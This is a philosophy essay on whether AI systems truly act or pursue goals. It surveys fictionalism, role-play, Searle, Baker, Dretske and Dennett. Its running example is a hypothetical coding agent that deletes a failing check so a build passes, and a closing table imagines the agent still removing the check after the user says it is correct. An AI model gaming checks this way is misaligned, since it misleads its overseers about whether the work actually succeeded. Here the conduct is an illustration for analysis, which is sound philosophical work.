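Many writers try to avoid both the mistake and the metaphor by putting the doubtful word in inverted commas, as in "the agent 'decided' to delete the check". Fossa, in *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension*, treats this habit as a symptom of a problem with our vocabulary. When we describe self-driving cars or conversational programs, words for tools leave something out, while words for living things imply too much. We use the words for living things anyway because these systems resemble living things in some ways, and Fossa calls this the game of semantic extension.

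The similarities are real, since engineers design these systems to carry out functions that only organisms used to carry out. Fossa borrows the phrase "operative images" from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who used it for machines that can do the original's work without looking anything like it. The danger is that people who use the same word for the organism and the machine will go from thinking that the machine imitates the organism to thinking that it duplicates it, and so overlook important differences.

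Inverted commas are a poor defence against this, because readers can see that the writer has reservations about a word but not what they are. "The agent 'decided' to delete the check" could mean that the agent never compared any alternatives, that it compared them without being aware of doing so, or only that the writer would rather not argue about whether it decided. Experiments would be needed to find out whether ordinary speakers feel any need for the commas. Fossa thinks that we cannot stop playing the game, since we have only ordinary language to play it in, and recommends that we use the familiar word and explain where the likeness ends. A programmer following this advice might write that the agent deleted the check as a step toward a passing build, and add that there is no evidence in the log that it registered this as cheating.

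Extending a word to new cases can also change how we think about the original ones. Fossa warns that people may start to describe human activities by technological criteria because these are easier to measure. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, make this their central worry about words like "language" and "understanding". They argue that if people keep using such words literally of language models without adjusting for the differences, the meanings will gradually come to fit what the machines do. Figdor welcomes the loss of the human standard, but Birhane and McGann see language as something that embodied and vulnerable people do together, and they think we would lose sight of what matters in it.

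Their worry has some force for words people rely on when deciding whom to trust. If "understands" came to mean "scores well on reading tests", a company could truthfully advertise that its program understood patients, and patients would take the word in its older sense. But one of Birhane and McGann's own analogies counts against this worry. They write that we should no more treat a model's output as the same phenomenon as human language than expect an Airbus to teach us anything important about how hummingbirds fly. Airliners and hummingbirds both literally fly, though by different mechanisms, and using the same word for both hasn't distorted anyone's idea of a hummingbird.

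### Make-believe

Fictionalists about a kind of talk hold that it is a useful pretence, correct within a story but not asserted as fact. The version most often applied to AI comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. When children agree that the floor is lava, they set a rule about what to imagine. The real carpet is a prop, because its edges determine where the imaginary lava ends. Walton also noticed that we sometimes play such games to learn about the props. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine a boot and learn where in Italy the town is.

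Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies this to the text that chatbots produce. According to most philosophical theories of meaning, that text should be meaningless. Some require a speaker who intends to communicate, some a speaker who follows conventions it could have broken, and others the right causal connections between words and things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, have since defended the argument from intentions. Mallory accepts that the outputs are literally meaningless but argues that people who read them as meaningful are not deluded, because they are playing a game in which a character has written to them.

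Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that parodied a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. He thought such programs could induce delusions in normal people. Mallory points out that if the secretary had truly believed the program was a person, she would have believed other things too, such as that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. She was more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death and would rather not have a colleague watching.

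On this account, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false but still useful, because a listener can work out what it implies about the real film. "The agent deleted the check to make the build pass" would work in the same way, since it is true within the pretence and we can learn something about the log from it. But Mallory limits the theory to the chatbots of the time, and it concerns the meaning of text. A deletion doesn't depend on meaning, because the operating system removes the file when it receives the command.

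Some philosophers who don't believe in other possible worlds still talk about them by silently adding "according to the fiction". *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* (Fisher, 2025) proposes putting the same phrase in front of every statement about AI agents. On this view, AI agents exist, make decisions and are accountable for them only in the fiction, which developers create by giving the system its persona, goals and limits.

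Fisher's aim is practical. Suppose an AI agent's advice leads to a psychiatric patient getting the wrong drug. It may be unclear who is responsible if everyone has treated the agent as an oracle. Fisher argues that if everyone had instead understood from the start that the agent was a fictional provider of care, the psychiatrist and the health system would know that they were responsible.

### Role-play

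Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the chatbot's own behaviour as a pretence, in which it plays a character such as a helpful assistant. Its instructions introduce the character, and the conversation adds detail. We can then use words like "believes" and "wants" for the character without applying them to the program. They write that a dialogue agent acts but "doesn't act *for itself*", though it can play a character who does.

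The comparison with an actor is imperfect, as Shanahan and colleagues recognise. A person playing twenty questions normally settles on an object at the start, but a chatbot that has written nothing down does not. It produces answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object. Shanahan and colleagues therefore picture the model as maintaining a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on. They add that the model could fix an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. A coding agent that writes out a plan before acting does something similar, so this evidence against a settled purpose applies less to it than to the chatbots of 2023.

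They add that it is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice behind the characters. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran an experiment that complicates this. They gave models historical personas, such as Charles Darwin in 1882, and tested whether this changed how the models internally represented statements that were believed at the time but are now known to be false. They measured this with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. They set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

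Prompting alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the persona every time, but it hardly changed the model's internal representation of truth. Even training the model on 300 in-character answers moved the false period beliefs only 0.05 toward the true end. The shift was larger in emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples behaves maliciously much more generally. In that case, false statements about historical evils moved by 0.28.

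These results suggest that pretence in a language model is sometimes a fact about the model that researchers can look for, and that some outputs are more of a pretence than others. They don't show whether the agent that deleted the check had a goal, because the probes concern the truth of statements, not purposes. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may be detecting only something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear.

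Shanahan's later clarification also weakens any blanket appeal to role-play. Shanahan explains that language models don't "literally" have beliefs in the sense that the word isn't always appropriate for them without caveats. One reason is that a simple chatbot can't check whether a particular pot is full of water and change its mind accordingly. Fewer caveats are needed as systems gain cameras, tools and the ability to run code. A coding agent can run a test, find that it fails and respond by doing something different, which brings it closer to the cases the word "belief" is meant for.

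### Who deleted the file?

Fictional characters can't delete real files, but after the agent has finished, the check is gone from the disk. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* illustrates the contrast with Tolkien's hobbit Frodo. A reader moved by Frodo is moved by Tolkien's story, whereas a language model responds to what we write and so affects us itself. The post concludes that such systems are virtual rather than fictional, as an online shopping cart is. Shanahan and colleagues also allowed that once a system can send email, the distinction between acting for itself and merely playing someone who does "starts to look a little moot", and that a user tricked into sending real money would find little consolation in that distinction.

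Fisher grants that a fictional agent's commands have "causal efficacy" but doesn't explain how a fictional individual comes by it. Walton's theory offers a better reply. In an example of Mallory's, the actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana. If he jabs too hard and leaves a real bruise, the actor caused it with a real banana, and Brutus did not. Similarly, a real program running on a real computer removed the file. The agent who wanted a passing build exists only in the story, and we don't need a fictional cause to explain the removal.

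This answers the question about the cause, but it conflicts with Fisher's view that every statement about AI agents belongs inside the fiction. Programmers who say that "the agent" deleted the check are usually talking about the program, and the fictionalist has just agreed that the program removed the file. The first half of the sentence is then literally true, and only the purpose is still part of the fiction.

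But the purpose seems to explain why the program, out of perhaps thousands of files, removed the one that kept it from passing. On stage, we can explain why the banana moved toward Caesar without crediting Brutus with a mind, because the actor playing him has one. Keeling and Street (2026) make the same point about the role-playing game Dungeons and Dragons in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. When Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard, we can predict the game by attributing wishes to the queen and the bard. But we predict it better by attributing minds only to the two players, because Roberta's wish to keep the game enjoyable also explains what happens when she steps out of character.

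In the case of the coding agent, it is hard to find anyone who plays Roberta's part. The developers wrote the persona but did not plan this deletion. The user may have been asleep at the time, and so not imagining anything. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the underlying model has no agenda of its own. Keeling and Street also reject the idea that a hidden mind in the model acts out the character, partly because several models may contribute to a single conversation.

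Keeling and Street also deny that users merely project a mind onto the character, as the castaway Chuck does with Wilson, a volleyball, in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways predicting Wilson's behaviour independently would have no reason to agree, since the ball does nothing to correct them, whereas two users who made the same wrong prediction about a chatbot would both find out from its reply. Keeling and Street conclude that the character plausibly has a mind of its own. They rely on Daniel Dennett's view that a system has mental states if attributing them is the best way to predict its behaviour, and a fictionalist can reject that view.

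The fictionalist still has to explain why that file was deleted and not another, and can do so by appealing to training. Developers rewarded the model for passing builds, which made it likely to produce whatever commands led to a passing build. This explanation doesn't refer to a character or a mind, but it does describe a system shaped by past success to bring about a certain result by varied means, and many people would call that having a goal. The fictionalist needs a reason to disagree, and the theory of make-believe doesn't provide one.

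### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes the systems we talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that involve neither pretence nor a commitment to real mental states. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, and quasi-desires work in the same way. Interpretivists think that this is all there is to believing, but most philosophers disagree, so Chalmers offers it only as a definition of the new term. "Quasi" does not mean "fake", because the definition leaves open whether the system also has real beliefs.

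In these terms, the agent quasi-desired a passing build, quasi-believed that deleting the check would produce one, and therefore deleted it. The terms have a defined technical sense, and a programmer can assert this explanation as fact without imagining anything. The explanation would be false if the agent deleted old checks whether or not the build was passing.

Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", in a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A Roomba vacuum with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape. Congdon objects that even ELIZA would quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon also objects that a single instruction to play a villain instantly reverses a language model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like context-dependent predictions than psychological states.

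The complaint about villains may assume too narrow a view of behaviour. The model that Sturgeon and colleagues trained on in-character answers stood by the persona's false claims only 14 percent of the time when they asked whether it was sure. Someone reading the whole exchange could reasonably conclude that the model had been playing a part. That evidence is limited, since a model may also back down from things it represents as true. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is less cautious than Chalmers about the words themselves. It defends attributing actual beliefs and desires to language models, so long as we understand these states in undemanding terms, and recommends more care with consciousness.

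It takes little to have a quasi-desire, but the coding agent has them and the volcano does not. Supposing that the agent wants a passing build helps a programmer guess what it will do when the file is locked, whereas nobody gets better at predicting eruptions by supposing that the mountain wants the village gone. A sceptic can accept this and compare the agent with a vacuum cleaner instead, but it would still be literally true that the agent quasi-desired a passing build.

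## Arguments that AI systems only seem to act

According to the restated objection, an AI system can literally delete a file but has neither minimal nor intentional agency. This claim needs an argument, because a coding agent that edits a program, runs a test and then tries something else looks as if it has a goal. Sceptics have said that this appearance is misleading because computers have no minds, because their goals are really other people's, or because language models only predict the next word.

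### Searle on doors and running water

We say that an automatic door knows when to open and that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) argued that we talk this way because we make tools to serve our purposes and find it natural to speak as if the purposes were theirs. He considered such talk metaphorical and thought it proved nothing about the tools themselves. He insisted that an adding machine has no understanding at all, not even a partial one like his own grasp of German.

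Searle's argument depends on intentionality, the philosophical term for being about something. Despite its name, it has no special connection with intending. If Anna fears that she will miss her train, her fear is about the train whatever anyone else thinks. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle calls this kind of intentionality intrinsic. The timetable on the wall is also about the train, but only because people use its marks that way, so its intentionality is derived. Water running downhill has neither kind. *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser 1994) quotes Searle's example of people who say that water "tries to get to the bottom of the hill". The water only behaves as if it were trying, which Searle calls as-if intentionality and does not count as intentionality at all.

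The word "test" in the coding agent's log is about a test because English speakers use the word that way, so its intentionality is derived. If Searle is right, the agent's apparent wish for a passing build has only as-if intentionality.

Searle warned that if we took as-if cases at face value we would find minds everywhere, since we can treat anything as if it had one. Applied to the coding agent, his warning becomes this argument:

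1. The agent's behaviour shows only that it acts as if it had a goal.
2. Water running downhill also acts as if it had a goal.
3. Water has no goals.

Conclusion: the agent's behaviour does not show that it has a goal.

Hauser objects that this erases distinctions we already draw. His computer's operating system was DOS. He thinks we hear "DOS maliciously erased my files because it hates me" as a figure of speech, but not "DOS recognized the print command". DOS behaved very much like something that recognises commands and hardly at all like something that hates. We rely on such differences to decide which mental states to credit to people and animals, and we can do the same for machines without crediting water with any.

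Premise 2 is true only in a weak sense. Water that runs into a hollow stays there, even if a lower valley lies beyond the rim, because it can only move downhill from where it is. An animal trying to reach the valley would climb out. The coding agent is more like the animal, because when editing the program didn't produce a pass, it found another way to get one. If we require that something be able to pursue the same end by different means, we exclude water and volcanoes but not every machine.

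This would not satisfy Searle, who held that no behaviour is enough, however flexible.

### The Chinese room and the robot

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to those he receives, identifying the symbols only by shape. The people outside call what they send in "questions" and what they get back "answers". Searle becomes so good at this that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

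A coding agent does more than answer questions, because its outputs change files. Researchers at Yale raised a similar point against Searle. They proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it could move around and act on things. Searle replied by imagining himself in the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program. Similarly, if the symbols he handed out were commands to a computer, Searle could delete a check without knowing there was one.

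Critics at Berkeley replied that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer is less convincing about goals than about understanding. Suppose the rules are a chess program and the symbols stand for moves. Searle could win a game without knowing that he was playing, so he would not be trying to checkmate anyone. Yet the moves would still work toward checkmate, and they would change if the opponent blocked an attack. Searle can call this only as-if goal-seeking, but then he must also claim that having a goal requires a mind. The Chinese room doesn't establish that claim, because it was designed to test for understanding.

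According to Hauser's summary, Keith Gunderson replied to him that programmed devices that propel themselves do act, but denied that they have the mental properties their acts seem to reveal. Anyone who takes this position can agree with Searle about minds and still reject the façon de parler objection.

Searle's view suits Wong's sceptics better than Reid's did. Reid's standard excluded bees along with lava, whereas Searle ties minds to the causal powers of brains, and bees have brains. He says that we credit dogs and apes with mental states partly because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. But he allows that Martians might have minds made of different materials, and that a manufactured machine could think if it duplicated the relevant powers of the brain. He leaves it to science to discover what else has these powers,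 so his argument excludes only machines whose sole claim to a mind is the program they run.

### Baker on the first person

Lynne Rudder Baker's *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981) argues that an agent must be able to form intentions, that forming intentions requires a first-person perspective, and that machines lack this perspective. Having it means being able to think of oneself as oneself, and not merely as someone who fits a description.

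Baker imagines a millionaire called J. Johnson who is hit on the head, loses his memory and ends up on a sheep farm in Vermont. He reads about the missing J. Johnson in the newspaper and comes to believe that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is, because he doesn't know that he is J. Johnson. However much he reads about the missing man, nothing in the facts compels him to think "That's me." Baker infers that nobody could program a first-person perspective, because programs work by applying rules to information and there is no rule for taking this step.

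Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, replies that Baker asks too much even of people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping a sabre-toothed tiger would lose valuable seconds. Baker's argument would also rule out bees, which presumably have no concept of themselves. Baker later recognised a simpler kind of agency, which she called minimal agency and attributed to dogs and infants. Berkich cites her example of a dog digging up a bone. The dog's reasoning, she writes, is roughly "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there." The dog reasons from its own point of view but needs no concept of itself. Once we accept minimal agency, a machine's lack of self-consciousness no longer shows that it can't act.

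### Borrowed purposes

Hauser's case for machine action is open to a different objection. He imagines a robot in place of the person who turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. In his view, the robot, like the person, turns on the light on purpose, because people designed and programmed it to do that and not to alert burglars. But if that is the reason, the purpose seems to belong to those people rather than to the robot.

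The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in "Machines and the Mental" (1985) that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to rational agents. His reason, quoted in Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), is that machines have no access to what their symbols mean. Dretske thought that if a symbol has its meaning only because we use it to communicate, that meaning is irrelevant to what the machine is doing. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he adds that computers do not truly deal with numerical information, since information must be relevant to whatever is manipulating the symbols. On this view, it is more accurate to say that we add with a calculator than that the calculator adds.

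*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport 2005) debates this case. As Hauser explains it, Dretske required symbols to be causally connected to what they stand for, as our word "dog" is connected to the sight and sound of dogs. Hauser replies that nobody can see or hear a number, so the most we can require is that the calculator can count something, and it can count key presses. Rapaport answers that calculators think only in a weak and unexciting sense. The coding agent meets Dretske's requirement more fully than the calculator, because the word "failed" appears in its log when a test has failed, and what the agent does next depends on that.

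Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, applies the tool view to present-day AI. Rehak argues that people set the "intentions" of AI systems from outside, and that manufacturers adjust a system that doesn't serve its purpose, as they would any other tool. To call such systems agents, in Rehak's view, is to divert attention from the companies and public authorities that are actually responsible. We can set out the argument as follows:

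1. A system acts, in any sense that a volcano does not, only if the goal it serves is its own.
2. The goals of AI systems belong to the people who make or use them.

Conclusion: AI systems do not act in any sense that a volcano does not; people act by using them.

Dennett describes a machine that fits premise 2. A vending machine built to accept American quarters is moved to Panama, where the local quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal. Accepting a quarter-balboa would have been a mistake in the United States, but in Panama the machine makes a mistake when it accepts an American quarter. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what counts as success depends entirely on what its owners want from it.

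The coding agent fits this argument less well. Deleting the checks was a failure by the programmer's standard, so if the agent was working toward a passing test, its behaviour was directed in a way the programmer would have rejected. The developers who rewarded passing tests during training didn't want it to delete checks either.

A more familiar version of the objection is that computers can only do what we tell them. Berkich compares this picture to a wind-up toy car whose route is set by notches in a plastic disk, so whoever cut the notches decided the route. By contrast, mission control gave the Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity* a destination, and the rovers mapped the ground, compared possible routes and took one that nobody on Earth had picked.

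Rehak allows for something similar. Rehak writes that people have to set the goals and rules of so-called autonomous systems, and that the system then "dynamically pursues the given tasks". That comes close to describing minimal agency. Rehak denies that these systems have a richer kind of agency, which involves conscious decision and responsibility, but bees presumably lack that too. Rehak also says that AI systems are deterministic, apart from randomness that developers deliberately build in. This would separate them from bees only if we knew that bees were not deterministic.

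### The hired assistant

People also work toward goals that others have set. If an employer asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight to Oslo, the assistant compares fares and books the flight. The goal came from the employer, but no one would conclude that the assistant did nothing. So premise 1 is false if a goal counts as one's own only when it originates with oneself.

The comparison fails because the assistant already had aims, such as paying her rent, and took on the employer's goal because it served them. She can ask for more money or resign, and she will still want things if the company closes. The coding agent did not accept its task to serve aims it already had. Even its readiness to pursue whatever the user asks for is a result of training. The assistant's case therefore shows that a goal can be yours even if it came from someone else, but it does not show that this is possible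 if you had no goals to begin with.

A sheepdog makes a closer comparison. Breeders selected its ancestors for herding, and a shepherd trained it to move sheep where the shepherd wants them. The dog never agreed to any of this, but it is still the one that heads off a straying ewe. Even so, the shepherd trained it with things it already wanted, such as food and praise, so its borrowed goal builds on its own wants. When developers "reward" a language model, they adjust the numbers inside it to make it more likely to behave the same way again, without giving it anything it wants. The model may have had no wants of its own for this training to build on.

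Dennett argues that we shouldn't require a goal to have no outside source, because our own goals would fail that test. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the sleeping capsule. The robot must find energy, avoid dangers and perhaps form alliances with other robots, all without guidance from its sleeping owner. It will make its own plans, some of which may work against its owner. If the robot's goals are still merely borrowed from the sleeper, Dennett says, then ours are borrowed from our genes, since natural selection shaped us as machines for preserving those genes.

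Dennett admits that the engineer has foresight and natural selection has none, but this difference may matter more than he allows. One can borrow a purpose only from something that has one, and genes have none, so perhaps our goals are our own because nobody gave them to us. But this defence has an awkward consequence. If engineers built a bee that was physically identical to an ordinary one and visited the same flowers for the same nectar, the sceptic would have to say that only the ordinary bee acts, purely because of where the two came from.

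Dretske allowed that an artefact could have goals or meanings of its own. He told Dennett that we could in principle create one that acquired original intentionality, though not one that had it from the moment of creation. Engineers assign some functions to a machine when they design it, but Dretske thought that its internal states could acquire functions nobody assigned as it learned from its environment. By this standard, language models are much better candidates than the computers he was writing about in 1985, because they acquire most of their abilities through training and their developers do not decide in advance what each internal state will do.

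Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between the period when a state acquires its meaning and the later period when it can misrepresent something. Many language models have something like this line, since developers stop adjusting a model before they release it. But the developers also choose what to reward, so one could argue that they assign the model's overall function even if they don't know how its parts carry it out. Dretske's concession makes it possible for trained systems to have goals of their own, but it doesn't settle whether they do.

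### "It only predicts the next word"

Searle granted that we would credit a sufficiently convincing robot with a mind, but only until we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. Many people now reason in the same way about language models. A chatbot, as Rehak describes it, adds one very likely word after another until its response is complete. From this description, the argument proceeds as follows:

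1. A language model produces all its outputs by predicting the next word.
2. This fully explains what it does.
3. If we can fully explain what a system does without mentioning goals, it has no goals.

Conclusion: a language model has no goals.

Premise 1 needs a qualification. Developers first train a model to continue texts as their authors did, so its outputs reflect what people are likely to write. If developers then train it by rewarding some outputs over others, its outputs also reflect what earned rewards. The model still produces text piece by piece, but a command to delete a check need not be a guess at what a typical programmer would have written next.

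In conversation, people usually skip premises 2 and 3 and go straight from the mechanism to the conclusion. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this the "just an X" fallacy. One of their examples is Gary Marcus's remark that large language models are little more than "autocomplete on steroids". They point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is *just* a basketball player. Similarly, a Van Gogh painting consists of pigments in oil but is also an artistic treasure.

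Cappelen and Dever also reject the version that includes premise 2. They ask what next-word prediction is supposed to explain. A sceptic who says it explains how models understand and answer questions has admitted that models do these things, while one who leaves these abilities out has assumed what the argument was meant to prove. The sceptic can avoid this dilemma, because both sides can agree on a neutral list of things to explain, such as the words the model produced, the commands that ran and the file that disappeared. Someone who explained all of these without mentioning goals would not be assuming that there were none, and the argument would then depend on premise 3.

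*Deflating Deflationism* sets two conditions for arguments of this kind. The mechanical explanation has to compete with the mental one, so that we can't accept both, and it has to be the better explanation. The paper is about mental states, not agency as such, but we can apply the same conditions to goals.

Sceptics have difficulty showing that a mechanical explanation of behaviour rules out an explanation in terms of goals. A neuroscientist might explain why a woman picked up her umbrella by describing what happened in her brain, and few of us would infer that she didn't want to stay dry. A sceptic who argues that AI systems have no goals because they only multiply matrices has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to people and their neurons. Pointing out that developers trained the model to predict text doesn't help either. Completing "2 + 2 =" is both a next-word problem and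 an arithmetic problem, so a model might learn arithmetic while learning to predict.

The mechanical explanation is simpler, because it doesn't mention goals. But *Deflating Deflationism* argues that it is uninformative, since it would fit any output. If the coding agent had repaired the fault instead of deleting the check, that would have been next-word prediction too. The claim that the agent was trying to get a passing build, however, could turn out to be wrong, for instance if the agent gave up as soon as it found the file locked.

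The sceptic could claim more specifically that models only match superficial patterns, and predict that they will fail on slightly altered versions of familiar problems. There is some evidence for this. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave that answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died instead. People make similar slips, though. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it should have been Noah. Neither mistake shows an inability to reason. The models' failure is evidence about how those models handled one kind of problem, and it doesn't follow from the fact that they predict words.

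*Deflating Deflationism* nevertheless concedes to the sceptic that when a model says it has experiences, its training on people's descriptions of their own experiences can plausibly explain this completely. That explanation competes with the explanation that the model really has experiences. The paper extends its caution about consciousness to rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency, which may all require a richly integrated mind. Similar caution applies when a coding agent writes that it deleted a check because it wanted the build to pass. People constantly explain themselves this way, so the model could have learned to produce such explanations whether or not they were true of it.

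Refuting the next-word argument doesn't show that AI systems have goals. If attributing goals to coding agents helped us understand them as little as attributing goals to volcanoes helps us understand eruptions, we should still reject the attribution.

### What each argument would prove

If Searle's argument succeeds, nothing has a mind merely because it runs a program. That would count against intentional agency in present AI systems, and "It lied" would be at best a metaphor. But the argument would establish the first premise of the restated objection only if minimal agency also required a mind.

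If the argument from borrowed purposes succeeds, it shows that AI systems do not own their goals. This is an odd way to support a comparison with volcanoes, which have no goals, borrowed or otherwise. The argument is more relevant to who is responsible when something goes wrong, but even there we don't need to deny that the system acts. An employer can be responsible for what a human assistant does on the employer's instructions, although the assistant plainly does it.

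The next-word argument would help the sceptic most if it succeeded, because it would remove our reason for thinking that these systems pursue goals, and minimal agency requires goals. It is also the easiest of the three to test, because programmers can check whether thinking about an agent's goals helps them predict its behaviour.

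## Ascribing agency because it explains behaviour

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought we could be right to say that machines believe and want things. He argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that such statements are legitimate when they express the same information about a machine as they would about a person, and useful when they help us understand how the machine works, predict what it will do or repair it.

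McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat that turns the heat off when a room is a degree too warm and on when it is a degree too cold. He said it could have three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and that its goal was for the room to be OK. He added that it has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo. He admitted that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and that he was partly trying to be provocative. Searle took the example as a reason to reject the whole approach.

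The vocabulary became more useful when the upstairs of McCarthy's house grew too hot. The upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat might have mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, the downstairs controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Each description would lead a plumber to check a different part of the house.

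Ascribing beliefs is more useful with computer programs. Someone with a program's complete code could in principle predict everything it did by simulating it, without mentioning beliefs, but McCarthy pointed out that the simulation might be a billion times too slow and that we often can't observe the program's current state. A programmer can also correct a fault by first working out what false belief would explain it, then looking for where in the code that belief arose.

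Other things being equal, he preferred the description that ascribes the fewest beliefs while still accounting for what the machine does, so he would ascribe none to a stone. Complexity does not settle whether to ascribe beliefs, since cars are more complex than thermostats but it is harder to say what a car believes.

The thermostat may fail McCarthy's own standard of legitimacy. If we hear that Anna believes the room is too cold, we expect her to close a window, fetch a jumper or complain. The thermostat can only signal to the furnace, so we learn much less from hearing that it believes the room is too cold.

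### Dennett's three stances

From the early 1970s, Dennett developed a related view by distinguishing three ways of predicting what something will do. All three can be applied to a chess program.

From the physical stance, we predict the computer's next move by applying the laws of physics to its materials and following the current through every circuit. This would take far too long. From the design stance, we ask what the program's parts are for and assume they work. Someone who could read the code might predict the next move this way without knowing any electronics.

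The intentional stance lets us predict a chess program's moves without knowing its electronics or code. We treat the program as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given where the pieces are, and what it ought to want, given that its purpose is to win. Then we predict that it will do what best serves its wants if its beliefs are true. If only one move avoids checkmate, we expect that move. Usually several moves look reasonable. Dennett estimated that the stance typically lets us rule out only about ninety percent of an opponent's legal moves, which still narrows forty legal moves to about four.

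The design and intentional stances save work but rely on assumptions that can fail. If we predict a mercury thermometer's reading from its design, we will be wrong at 500°C, because the mercury will have boiled. If we predict a chess program's moves from the intentional stance, we will be wrong whenever it plays badly.

Dennett defined an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. On his view, once we know a system is predictable in this way, there is no further question whether it really has beliefs and desires. Sceptics think there is, because the beliefs might exist only in the mind of the person making the predictions.

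### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers this worry with pictures made of dots. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots, in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, forming five black squares. A computer then reverses the colour of some dots at random. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. But if only nine dots are wrong, we can send the rule and a list of exceptions. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so the list takes about ninety bits.

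Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. When the computer reverses each dot with a probability of one half, there are so many exceptions that stating the rule and listing them is no shorter than listing every dot, and no pattern is left. Giving the whole picture a short name doesn't help, because a system with a name for every possible picture would need names as long as the dot-by-dot lists.

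Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are patterns in what people do. These patterns allow for exceptions, such as slips of the tongue, and capture something a physical description leaves out. In "True Believers" (1981), he imagined Martians who could predict every movement on Earth from physics alone. They would foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors, but they would not see that quite different movements would have placed the same order.

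A coding agent can remove a check with a one-line command, with a short script or by emptying the file. These would look unrelated in a list of electrical events, but "It is removing the check" describes all three.

### What the goal adds in each case

If the volcano wanted the village gone, we would expect it to send lava after the villagers when they rebuilt their houses on a nearby hill. The lava doesn't follow them, and we predict its path better from the slope of the ground. We could say that the volcano wants whatever happens, but that would fit every possible eruption and so wouldn't help us predict any of them.

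Detergent loosens grease wherever it meets it, so its chemistry explains its behaviour better than any goal would. The scarecrow does the same thing whether birds come or not. But we understand the birds better from the intentional stance, because they behave as if they believed a person was standing there.

We can correctly predict which way a young sunflower will turn by saying that it wants light, but we can also predict this from the fact that its stem grows faster on the shaded side. Ascribing a goal to a thermostat explains almost nothing that its design doesn't. If it wanted a warm room, we might expect it to try something else when the furnace failed, but it has no other way to heat the room.

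The coding agent that deleted the failing check could have acted differently, and more than one goal would explain what it did. It may have wanted a passing build. It may have wanted a working program and believed that the check was faulty. Or it may have been clearing out old files. All three explanations fit the deletion, but they predict different behaviour in other circumstances.

| Change to the situation | It wanted a passing build | It thought the check was faulty | It was clearing out old files |
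|---|---|---|---|
| The build is already passing. | It leaves the check alone. | It probably leaves the check alone. | It deletes the check anyway. |
| The file is locked. | It finds another way to get a pass. | It reports the problem or asks for access. | It moves on to the next old file. |
| The user says the check is correct. | It may still remove the check. | It repairs the program. | It deletes the check if the file is old. |
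| The file is new. | It still removes the check. | It still removes the check. | It leaves the check alone. |

These predictions could all be wrong, and a programmer can test them without understanding how the model works internally. If the agent does something different every time, with no connection to any of these goals, the sceptic has good evidence that "to make the build pass" was only a manner of speaking.

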